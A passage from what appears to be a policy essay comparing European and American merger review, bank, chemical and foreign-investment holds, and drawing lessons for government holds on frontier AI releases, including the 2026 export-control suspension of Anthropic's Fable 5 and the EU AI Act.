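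Those rulings left open how sure the Commission has to be. The question came up after it stopped Three from buying O2 in 2016. They were Britain's fourth and second largest mobile networks, and together they would have had more than 40% of the market, according to LexBlog. The General Court annulled the prohibition in 2020 and required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in July 2023, in CK Telecoms. According to White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission's approach to mergers in oligopolistic markets*, the Commission has to show with a "cogent and consistent body of evidence" that harm is "more likely than not". The Court reasoned that a forecast cannot meet a higher standard. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) argues that the ruling left the Tetra Laval approach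 intact.

The lower standard also fits the wording of the regulation, which requires the Commission to clear mergers that would not significantly impede competition and to prohibit those that would. If officials in the ventilator case put the chance of higher prices at 60%, CK Telecoms would require them to prohibit the deal. They could not have done so under the General Court's test, even though they thought the deal would probably do harm.

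An American judge who was 60% sure after a full trial would also block the merger, so the two systems require roughly the same certainty. But the American judge has to be that sure personally, while a judge in Luxembourg who would have put the chance at 40% could still uphold the prohibition, as long as the Commission's evidence could reasonably support its higher estimate.

### Booking's day in court

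On 9 September 2026, the General Court upheld the Commission's prohibition of Booking's acquisition of Etraveli Group, even though it found errors in the Commission's case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the prohibition of Booking's acquisition of Etraveli Group*, 2026). The court found that the Commission had made several errors in calculating how much Booking's share of the hotel market would grow, and that the true increase might be only a few tenths of a percentage point. It also found no proof that hotels would give Booking more of their rooms or drop other sites, or that Booking could charge them higher commissions.

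Booking lost because the Commission had a further argument. Travellers prefer a site with many hotels and hotels prefer a site with many travellers, so a market leader's advantage tends to grow. The court held that even a small gain can matter in such a market. Flights were also one of the few remaining routes to hotel customers that Booking did not dominate. The Commission only had to show that the deal would help to keep competition as weak as it was, not that competition would get noticeably worse.

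Booking had objected that the Commission's 2008 guidelines did not describe this kind of harm. The judges replied that the guidelines were not a complete list and that the Commission had no experience of such cases when it wrote them. They let the Commission rely on qualitative evidence, above all Booking's plans for a "connected trip", in which a customer buys every part of a holiday in one place. They also gave Booking's internal documents more weight than an economic study from the time of the review, according to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*.

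Defenders of the Commission can say that the judges reviewed its work closely enough to find the mistakes. Euronext's *Booking loses court fight against EU veto eTraveli deal* quotes Booking's spokesperson as saying that the Commission was wrong "both on the facts and on the law", and reports that the company might appeal. An appeal would cover only questions of law.

At trial, an American judge would have heard about the bad arithmetic before deciding whether to block the merger, and would probably have trusted the agency's other claims less. In Luxembourg, the errors came out three years after the agency's decision, and the judges asked whether the decision could stand without them. A sloppy calculation is therefore less likely to undo a decision under the Luxembourg court's review, provided the agency gave several reasons for its conclusion.

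### Why leave it to the agency

Even so, the Booking case is a good argument for using specialist officials. The merger did not fit the usual patterns, and a judge who relied on market shares and precedent might well have allowed it, as a judge in Texas did when Tempur Sealy bought Mattress Firm. The Commission's staff spent close to a year studying the travel industry, read the company's plans and asked hotels what they expected. They developed a theory that a court later found sound, despite mistakes in their figures.

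Officials judging a frontier AI model would be in a similar position, with test results in place of market shares. An agency can hire specialists in such tests, as the Commission has done to enforce the EU AI Act.

Expertise does not guarantee the right answer. The Commission prohibited the Booking deal, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which also has specialist staff, had cleared it in September 2022 after a short first-stage review, according to Macfarlanes' *Booking/eTraveli*.

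An agency that can issue its own prohibition also does not need to win an early court hearing. The FTC needed to win one over the mattress merger, and it lost. The Commission can take the time the regulation gives it, and an inexperienced judge cannot let a harmful deal go ahead by refusing a temporary order. A mistaken prohibition by the Commission keeps the companies apart for some years, but if an American judge wrongly refuses an order, the government may have to break up a company that has already merged its factories.

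Under Article 20, the Commission must also publish its decisions at the end of in-depth reviews, including those that allow a merger, so the public can read its reasons. American agencies have to justify themselves in court when they sue, but rarely have to explain why they let a deal through. The Commission published the text of the Booking decision within a year of the prohibition, and lawyers soon found plenty in it to criticise. Weil's *Tech M&A in a shifting regulatory landscape* complained that the new theory came "without obvious guardrails".

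Companies also benefit from dealing with one authority instead of many. Paramount notified the Commission of its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 2 June 2026. The Commission approved it seven weeks later, after Paramount promised to end its stake in a European film-distribution venture with Universal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves Paramount*. National competition authorities in the EU cannot now reopen the case, although a government may still intervene to protect security or media diversity. In the United States, the deal still faces the lawsuit by twelve states.

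The fines for misleading information may be the part of the Commission's system most worth copying for AI. An agency that decides for itself depends on what the company tells it, and a developer knows far more about its own model than any official does. The Commission fined Kingspan five years after the company gave its misleading answers, even though the deal never happened. In October 2026 the Commission also accused a private equity firm of giving it incorrect information about a €19 billion purchase of an Italian telephone network, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). The Commission could withdraw its approval of that deal as well as fine the firm.

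### Investigator, accuser and judge

The usual complaint about the Commission is that the same institution investigates a merger, accuses the companies and then rules on its own accusation. The officials who wrote the statement of objections to Booking also read Booking's reply and drafted the decision. Ferguson cited much the same objection as a reason for moving the FTC's merger cases to federal court.

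The Commission has several replies. A hearing officer from outside DG COMP runs the oral hearing and settles disputes over access to the file. The member states comment on the draft, and commissioners who had no part in the investigation make the final decision. After the court defeats of 2002, the Commission appointed a chief competition economist and began asking officials from outside the case team to look for weaknesses in its argument. It also points to Airtours and Tetra Laval, which show that judges will annul a decision when the evidence doesn't support it.

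Critics answer that none of these people can overrule the case team when it matters. The hearing officer deals only with procedure, the officials who review the draft are the case team's colleagues, and the advisory committee can only advise. The commissioners can reject the draft, but they did not attend the hearing and rely on DG COMP to understand the file. They are also politicians. In 2019 the French and German governments wanted Siemens and Alstom to merge their train businesses. The Commission, to its credit, resisted them and prohibited the deal, but a judge would not have faced that sort of lobbying.

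The courts are the remaining check, but ION Analytics' *Booking takes one for the team with Etraveli EU appeal* calls suing over a prohibition "generally a losing proposition", because the deal is long gone by the time of the judgment. Tetra Laval was an exception because it already owned the Sidel shares when it won, and it was able to keep them. Most companies give up much earlier. The European Commission (2025) recorded 56 deals withdrawn during in-depth reviews up to May 2025, well above its total of prohibitions. Some of those companies will have withdrawn for commercial reasons, but where the Commission's objections were the reason, its preliminary view settled the matter without a ruling from anyone outside the Commission.

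Defenders of the Commission's system can fairly reply that American merger cases also tend to end with the first ruling, but in America that ruling comes from a judge who did not bring the case. Companies in Brussels have real protection before the decision, because they can see the Commission's file and answer every objection, and the Commission must decide by a deadline. But no independent person weighs the facts while the deal can still go ahead.

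Britain tried to deal with this inside the agency. When it set up the Competition and Markets Authority in 2014, it gave in-depth cases to panel members who had not taken part in the first stage. Such a panel is still part of the agency and relies on its staff, but it can say no before the companies abandon the merger.

A late judgment would be even less useful to an AI developer than to a merging company. Booking waited two years and nine months for its judgment, and paid for a case that could not revive the deal it had agreed in 2021. A developer whose model had lost its lead over competitors after a few months would have little reason to sue at all. The courts developed the Commission's standard of proof in cases that Airtours, Tetra Laval and Three brought against their prohibitions. If AI developers did not bring such cases, an AI agency could go for years without a judge examining its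 evidence.

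## The case for a mixed system: short agency holds that lead to a judge

A company that disagrees with a European prohibition has to sue, and its deal stays frozen until the court rules. American bank law also freezes the deal, but it requires the government to sue. In 1976, Congress considered extending that rule to all large mergers. Congress has combined agencies, courts and deadlines differently in other fields, and in one of them it later moved much of the court's power to the agency.

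### Bank mergers: the lawsuit is the hold

Two American banks that want to merge need approval from a federal banking regulator, which weighs competition alongside the banks' finances and the needs of the places they serve. Under the Bank Merger Act of 1966, they must ordinarily wait another 30 days after approval to complete the merger. If the Justice Department thinks the regulator got competition wrong, it has to sue within that time. Filing suit triggers an automatic stay, which suspends the regulator's approval "unless the court shall otherwise specifically order".

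The wait shrinks to five days in an emergency. It disappears if the regulator must act immediately to prevent a bank's probable failure, as the 1979 ruling *United States v. First National State Bancorporation* explains. *Title 12, Banks and Banking* of the U.S. Code applies the same stay to purchases by companies that own banks.

The judge examines the antitrust question afresh and owes the regulator no deference. In a 1967 decision on bank mergers in Houston and Philadelphia, the U.S. Supreme Court also held that banks must prove any claim that a merger's benefits to the community outweigh its harm to competition.

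The Court also read the stay broadly. Trial judges had dismissed both government complaints, yet the Court wrote that unless a complaint is frivolous, "a stay is essential until judicial remedies have been exhausted". A federal judge in Michigan quoted that line in *First Midland Bank & Trust Co. v. Chem. Finan. Corp* (1977) but declined to treat frivolousness as the only ground for lifting a stay. A bank brought that suit. The statute applies to "any action" under the antitrust laws, so a rival can trigger the stay as well as the government.

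In return, the banks get a certainty that other merging companies lack. If nobody sues within the 30 days, the merger becomes almost immune from antitrust attack, although the merged bank can still face a monopolisation claim. The Justice Department can't challenge the merger two years later, after seeing how prices moved, as it can with a mattress maker's merger.

Tempur Sealy was free to buy Mattress Firm once the FTC had lost in Texas. Under the bank rule, the two companies would normally have had to remain separate until the appeals ended. That helps the government if the trial judge was wrong, but does the companies great harm if the judge was right. The bank stay also has no end date, so court delays favour the government. Banks seldom fight these cases in court and usually agree instead to sell branches where the two networks overlap, often before the regulator has ruled.

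### The stay that Congress dropped in 1976

The antitrust agencies had wanted an automatic stay for ordinary mergers since the mid-1950s, according to *Premerger Notification*, a hostile account of the merger-filing rules by Latimer, a Washington lawyer. The bill that Senators Hart and Scott introduced in March 1975 included one. If an agency certified to a federal court that the public interest required delay, the companies would have had to wait until the court decided whether the merger was lawful. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division called the provision "crucial to an effective enforcement program".

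The Division's superiors disagreed. In February 1976 the deputy attorney general told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Ford administration opposed the stay. Several senators then filibustered, and the sponsors dropped the stay. In a White House memo to the president, *Senate Consideration of Omnibus Antitrust Legislation*, Buchen (1976) attributes the change to "strong opposition by the Administration and others" and adds that little controversy remained over the merger provisions.

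The records differ slightly on when the stay was removed. Buchen's memo of 1 September describes its removal as part of the compromise then before the Senate, but a Justice Department table attached to the memo marks the stay as already deleted from the bills that each chamber had passed. The Senate committee's report of 6 May still argued for the stay, so the Senate probably removed it on the floor soon afterwards. The Senate approved the compromise by 69 votes to 18 on 8 September (Voteview, *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 1179*, 1976), and the House accepted it eight days later by 242 to 138 (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 1180*, 1976).

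Instead of the stay, the agencies got a waiting period and a promise that courts would hear their requests for preliminary injunctions quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) still describes the waiting period as a chance to decide whether to sue. Latimer thought Congress had removed the bill's main purpose and kept its paperwork requirements.

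Neither Latimer nor Buchen gives the administration's reasons, but the objection is easy to guess. An official's certificate, with no supporting evidence, would have started a hold that lasted through the whole trial. The El Paso litigation had taken seven years to reach its decisive ruling, and few deals could survive a fraction of that delay. The proposal Congress rejected was a long hold that no judge had to approve, and nobody seems to have proposed a short one.

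### New chemicals before and after 2016

President Ford signed the merger law on 30 September 1976. Eleven days later he signed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a weak version of the power that Congress had just refused to give the antitrust agencies.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days beforehand, and the agency could extend the wait to 180 days. If the EPA did nothing, production could begin. If it suspected a risk but had too little information to judge, it could propose an order restricting or banning the chemical until the company supplied more. It had to propose the order at least 45 days before the wait ended. If the manufacturer filed detailed objections, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to ask a federal district judge for an injunction to restrict the chemical.

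So the manufacturer could cancel the order with one letter, and the government then had to bring and win a lawsuit. In practice the two sides usually avoided court by negotiating consent orders, in which the company accepted conditions such as protective equipment or limits on releases into water. Companies also agreed to pause the clock while they negotiated, much as merging companies sign timing agreements.

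The EPA was in a weak bargaining position because manufacturers did not have to run safety tests before notifying it of a new chemical. It often had to estimate toxicity from similar molecules, which is weak evidence in a contested hearing. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 32,000 new chemicals submitted since 1979. The EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for just over 3,500 of them, or roughly 11%. We can't tell from this figure how many dangerous chemicals got through, because some of the others were harmless and some companies withdrew risky ones.

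Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and the EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production can start. If the agency finds that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that it lacks the information to tell, it must issue an order restricting the chemical. A manufacturer's objection no longer cancels the order, but the manufacturer can ask a federal appeals court to set it aside. The court checks whether substantial evidence supports the order.

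The rule for missed deadlines changed as well. If the EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision. If the European Commission misses its deadline for reviewing a merger, the merger is treated as approved.

Reviews of new chemicals became much slower. By January 2017 more than 600 chemicals were waiting, according to the EPA. A 2023 GAO report found that the EPA finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. Companies asked for or agreed to some of the delay so they could submit more data before the EPA ruled.

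The EPA also examined chemicals more closely. By its own account, it had made formal safety findings on about 20% of submissions before 2016, and the new law required them for all. Restrictions became far more common than the earlier rate of one in ten, but the rate has depended on who runs the agency. During the first Trump administration, the EPA let many chemicals through without an order, relying on separate rules about new uses. The Biden administration ended that practice in March 2021. Judges have little influence on such changes if companies don't sue, and a company that needs the EPA's goodwill for its next chemical has a reason not to sue.

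The slowdown had causes besides removing the judge. Congress also required far more findings and stopped letting chemicals clear automatically when the agency didn't act, and the GAO traced many missed deadlines to staff shortages and poor planning. Still, officials have much less reason to avoid delay when no one can make a chemical without their approval than when they lose their chance to act at the deadline. A fee refund hasn't been enough to change that.

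### Foreign investment: short clocks and a president

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. It works to fixed deadlines and refers the hard cases to the president. The first review lasts up to 45 days and an investigation up to 45 more, with 15 extra days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the whole process takes at most 105 days, or 120 in extraordinary circumstances.

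Companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the clock, so the real wait can be longer. Most buyers don't have to file, but they do so because a cleared deal is largely safe from later action, while an unreviewed one can still be undone. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to give up an American business it had bought in 2017.

Since 2018 the committee has been able to suspend a pending deal while it investigates. Only the president can ban one permanently. To do so, he must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security, and must conclude that other laws don't deal with the problem adequately. The statute bars courts from reviewing his findings or his action. Presidents had used this power only about ten times by the end of 2025, partly because most companies abandon a deal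 once they learn that the committee will recommend a ban.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, close to a Navy training range, and told the committee only afterwards. The committee ordered it to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that Ralls could not challenge the president's judgment about security, but could claim that the government had taken its property without a fair procedure. The court said the government should have told Ralls what it was doing, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president decided.

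The ruling gives companies a right to argue with the government, but not before an independent decision-maker. Ralls later settled. A developer whose model officials had banned on security grounds would be in about the same position under a similar law. It could see and answer the unclassified test results, but the official who had relied on them would still decide.

Companies sometimes get a presidential ban reversed after a new president takes office. Joe Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025, and the companies sued. Donald Trump ordered a new review that April and allowed the purchase in June, on terms that gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions. The court never ruled on whether Biden's decision was sound.

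### Letting the antitrust agencies reject deals

In March 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mondaire Jones introduced the Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act, which would have let the FTC and the Justice Department reject ordinary mergers without a court order. It would also have banned some classes of merger, including any worth more than $5 billion and any that left a seller with more than 33% of a market. The imaginary $6 billion ventilator merger, with its 60% market share, would have exceeded both limits. The bill never received a vote.

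Supporters of the Warren bill argued that the courts had let markets become too concentrated, and that agencies with limited budgets couldn't afford to litigate against every large buyer. The bill would have saved money, but much of the saving would have come from its fixed thresholds, which Congress could ask judges to apply. A 2021 bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar took roughly that route, leaving the decision with a judge but requiring companies in the largest deals to prove that their merger would do no harm. Someone who finds American judges too lenient could therefore change the legal test, change who applies it, or do both. The Warren bill did both, so a vote for it would not have shown which change its supporters thought mattered more.

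### Why a hold should start at once and then lapse

A hold that an agency can impose immediately, and that ends on a fixed date unless a judge extends it, has the best claim to combine the two systems. None of these laws quite contains such a hold, but food law does. When the Food and Drug Administration has reason to believe that food is contaminated or mislabelled, it can detain the food for up to 20 days, or 30 if it needs the extra time to go to court. After that, the government needs a court action to keep the food off the market. The timetable is faster for perishable food. The Supreme Court has required film censors to follow a similar sequence, and some of the AI proposals in Congress include emergency orders that expire.

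The best argument for this design is that a short hold needs less evidence to justify it than a long one. Suppose that a hold costs an AI developer $20 million a day in lost sales, and that officials fear a release would cause $1 billion in damage, the level at which Anthropic's draft bill allows intervention. A ten-day hold would cost $200 million, so if it would prevent the damage, it is worth imposing when the chance of that damage is above 20%. A hold of 23 weeks, the length of a full European merger review, would cost $3.2 billion, so it would not be worth imposing even if the damage were certain. The daily figure is invented and the calculation ignores deaths, but whatever the numbers, each extra week requires a higher probability of harm or a larger harm to justify it.

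Officials can often meet the lower requirement immediately. They may have one alarming test result and not yet know whether it is reliable. Requiring them to prove their case that afternoon would let some dangerous releases go ahead, while letting them ban the model indefinitely on that result would block some harmless ones. A ten-day hold gives officials time to repeat the test and the developer time to explain the result. A judge can then decide on a longer hold with better evidence.

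The design also puts the work of suing on the government, whereas the European system leaves it to companies like Booking. If every hold either lapsed or went before a judge, the government would regularly have to defend its evidence in public. Officials would know this when they signed the order, and developers would learn from the rulings what kinds of test results can justify a hold. Under the chemicals law, the EPA imposed conditions for decades with few such rulings because it usually settled with the company first.

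### The costs of both systems

Opponents reply that judges can already act this fast. In the Edwards heart-valve case, the FTC got a temporary restraining order the day after it sued. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue one before hearing the other side, and it can last 14 days, about as long as the proposed agency hold. If a judge can order the same pause in a day, they argue, giving an agency that power adds little except the freedom to act without first convincing a judge.

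This is persuasive for a hosted model but much less so for open weights, where an order that comes a day after publication is too late. An official who could impose the hold within an hour could act faster than the court. But officials would have to know about the release beforehand, and with a week's notice they could have gone to the judge.

A second complaint is that the company loses ten days without a hearing and then has to litigate at full speed against officials who have already seen the evidence. The government is strained too, because the same specialists must run the tests and prepare to testify about them. The judge, with perhaps a week to understand unfamiliar results, may extend the hold simply because wrongly lifting it would be worse than wrongly extending it. The company would then face a long block based on less evidence than the European Commission gathers in a full review,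 and the judge's approval would make the block look well examined. Giving the judge more time would improve the ruling but lengthen the hold.

Short holds may well become long ones, too. Companies routinely agree to extend the time limits in ordinary merger law and in the laws discussed in this section, because the alternative is a lawsuit, a ban or an angry regulator. An AI developer would probably do the same, and a ten-day hold could last ten weeks without a judge seeing the case. Congress could forbid extensions, but a developer two days from fixing the problem would then have to go to court or abandon the release.

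The hardest detail is what happens if the judge hasn't ruled when the hold runs out. Under the bank rule the stay continues, so a slow court delays the banks' merger. If the hold lapsed instead, the public would bear the risk of a slow court, and a developer could release open weights before the judge ruled, which nobody could reverse. A deadline for the judge would help but can't guarantee a ruling. For a hosted model the hold could reasonably lapse, since a later order would still work. For open weights Congress would have to let the hold continue until the judge rules, and accept that some developers will lose weeks to a case the government shouldn't have brought.

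## Government holds already placed on AI models

The US government has already placed holds on AI models without Congress having designed a process for them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to force two released models offline, and officials asked another developer to limit a launch. In August the European Commission gained its own enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

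### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), federal officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

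At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that, according to a customer's later court complaint, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The complaint also mentions civil and criminal penalties.

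Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Doubts about Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, after researchers at Amazon reported a weakness in them. The Commerce Department did not publish its reasons. The closest thing to an explanation came from a senior White House official, who told Politico anonymously that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. An essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the government never publicly identified a specific threat.

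Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do what the report had shown Fable 5 doing. The company argued that holding every developer to that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about the danger in an open letter. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in statute.

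Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in defending its product. But even if its account is accurate, officials may have been right to act on 12 June. They had one worrying report and could not yet know how serious it was, which is when a short hold makes most sense. The reason for keeping the hold until the end of the month is less clear.

The Commerce Department and Anthropic were negotiating. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Anthropic trained an extra safeguard against the reported weakness, and accepted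 that Fable 5 would refuse more harmless requests as a result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the order looks more like a reaction to one report than a considered judgment of the model.

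The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and also reported by DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council essay points out that the two sides settled the terms in private, so the next developer can't tell what it would have to do to restore access to a model.

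### A licence instead of a lawsuit

The order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The department can also tell a single company, by private letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Officials have used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

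No judge took part because the law did not require one. Exporting a controlled item without a licence is an offence, so the department can stop exports just by declaring that the item needs a licence. Anyone who wanted the models back had to persuade a judge, whereas in an American merger case the agency has to do the persuading. Congress had made that harder by exempting export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

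The department cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the military-intelligence concern some basis in fact. But that regulation targets particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the order also shut out everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

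A bigger doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends questions over the internet and gets answers, but never receives the model's parameters or code. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think the department already had that power.

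The department could reply that rivals can copy a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. The export rules already let a company give a foreigner in the United States compiled software, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one. The essay also considers other legal routes, including economic sanctions, and concludes that none clearly supports the order.

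Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, did take the question to court. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute, and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company can't recover the competitive position it loses during a suspension.

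A week after Legion sued, the department lifted the controls. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion then dropped the case. No judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department can still argue that it has the power to issue such orders.

Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but did not join the suit. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, and it needed the Commerce Department's cooperation to get its models back. A company in that position will usually negotiate, as chemical manufacturers do with the EPA. Just Security reports that the dispute with the Pentagon led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out. The government could not easily disprove this because it had not published its reasons.

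The Fable 5 order most resembles an agency prohibition of a merger, because an official issued it and it would stay in force unless someone won a lawsuit against it. But the European Commission had to let Booking answer its case before ruling, while the Commerce Department only had to state that it saw an unacceptable risk. The department also had no deadline, and the models would have stayed offline if it had done nothing after 12 June, whereas a merger goes ahead if the Commission does nothing.

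The Atlantic Council essay suggests requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and having the order expire after 30 days unless they produce new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 hold, but the written finding might have, since Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to answer.

### Models held back at the government's request

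The government has also slowed releases without issuing an order. Before June, the administration opposed giving more civilian users access to Mythos, even though the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using it, according to The Next Web. No export restriction applied to Anthropic's models at that point, so the government's objection was the only obstacle it had imposed.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced a staged release of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company, reports that the developer had previewed the models' abilities to the government. Officials then asked the developer to start with a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said it expected a broader release in the coming weeks.

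A decent argument for releasing a model this way is that, if the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the people who defend hospitals and power grids can use it to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. The government can also make a request without a statute or a court hearing, and can adjust the request for each model.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's flagship model offline in one evening. The nearest equivalent in merger law is the timing agreement, which merging companies can bargain over because the agency's alternative is a lawsuit it might lose. OpenAI had less room to bargain because the government had just shown it could act without suing.

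A request also leaves a court almost nothing to review, because officials don't have to make a finding or meet a deadline, and the developer has agreed to wait. Legion had an order to cite when it sued, while a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could cite only OpenAI's own decision about when to sell it.

### Thirty days before release, by agreement

The administration had planned to handle new models through cooperation. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The rejected version reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to new models before release (TechTarget, 2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409, which allows up to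 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyberattack and cyber defence capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

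The 30 days therefore end when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that gave the government the full period and then gave its partners four weeks of early access would reach ordinary customers after about two months. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last. It also covers models only on the basis of their cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

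The order does not require developers to take part or wait. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5. This was consistent with the order's text, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. Developers therefore could not rely on section 3(c) as a promise that they would face no licence requirement.

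Taking part in the new framework does not protect a developer, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Officials helped test Fable 5 before its release, outside the framework, and the government still shut it down three days after launch. An American agency can also sue merging companies after the waiting period, but it then has to win in court.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. In August, CBS News reported an official's statement that it was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered,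 who had been allowed to read it, or whether a developer that joined could still share its models with other governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

That label may be too strong for a scheme that developers can legally ignore, but "voluntary" understates the pressure to take part. TechTarget warns that companies with government contracts may have to treat participation as an unofficial requirement. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and staff to work alongside official testers. Lutnick listed coordination on future models among the terms when he lifted the order, so for Anthropic, at least, cooperation before release had become part of the settlement that let it offer its product again.

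Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't see how officials have applied it to particular models. The government's more visible work in the autumn was on a separate AI accord between the White House and six technology companies. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These dates concern how the companies monitor themselves and do not give any official a period in which to review a model or the power to stop one.

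The executive order's arrangement looks most like the FTC's 1969 notification scheme, which had no waiting period. The developer decides whether to show the government its model and when to release it. Officials don't have to prove anything, because the order gives them no power to impose restrictions. If the government doesn't respond within the 30 days, the developer remains free to release the model, and there is no decision for a court to review. Unlike the FTC in 1969, however, the Commerce Department may be able to act much faster than a merger suit would allow if it objects to the model.

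### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. When the US government shut down Fable 5 in June, the Commission could not yet have used the Act to do the same in Europe.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model does if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

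Notification starts no waiting period, so a developer can release a model the day after notifying the Commission. If the Commission wants to act, it has to do so afterwards, using its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

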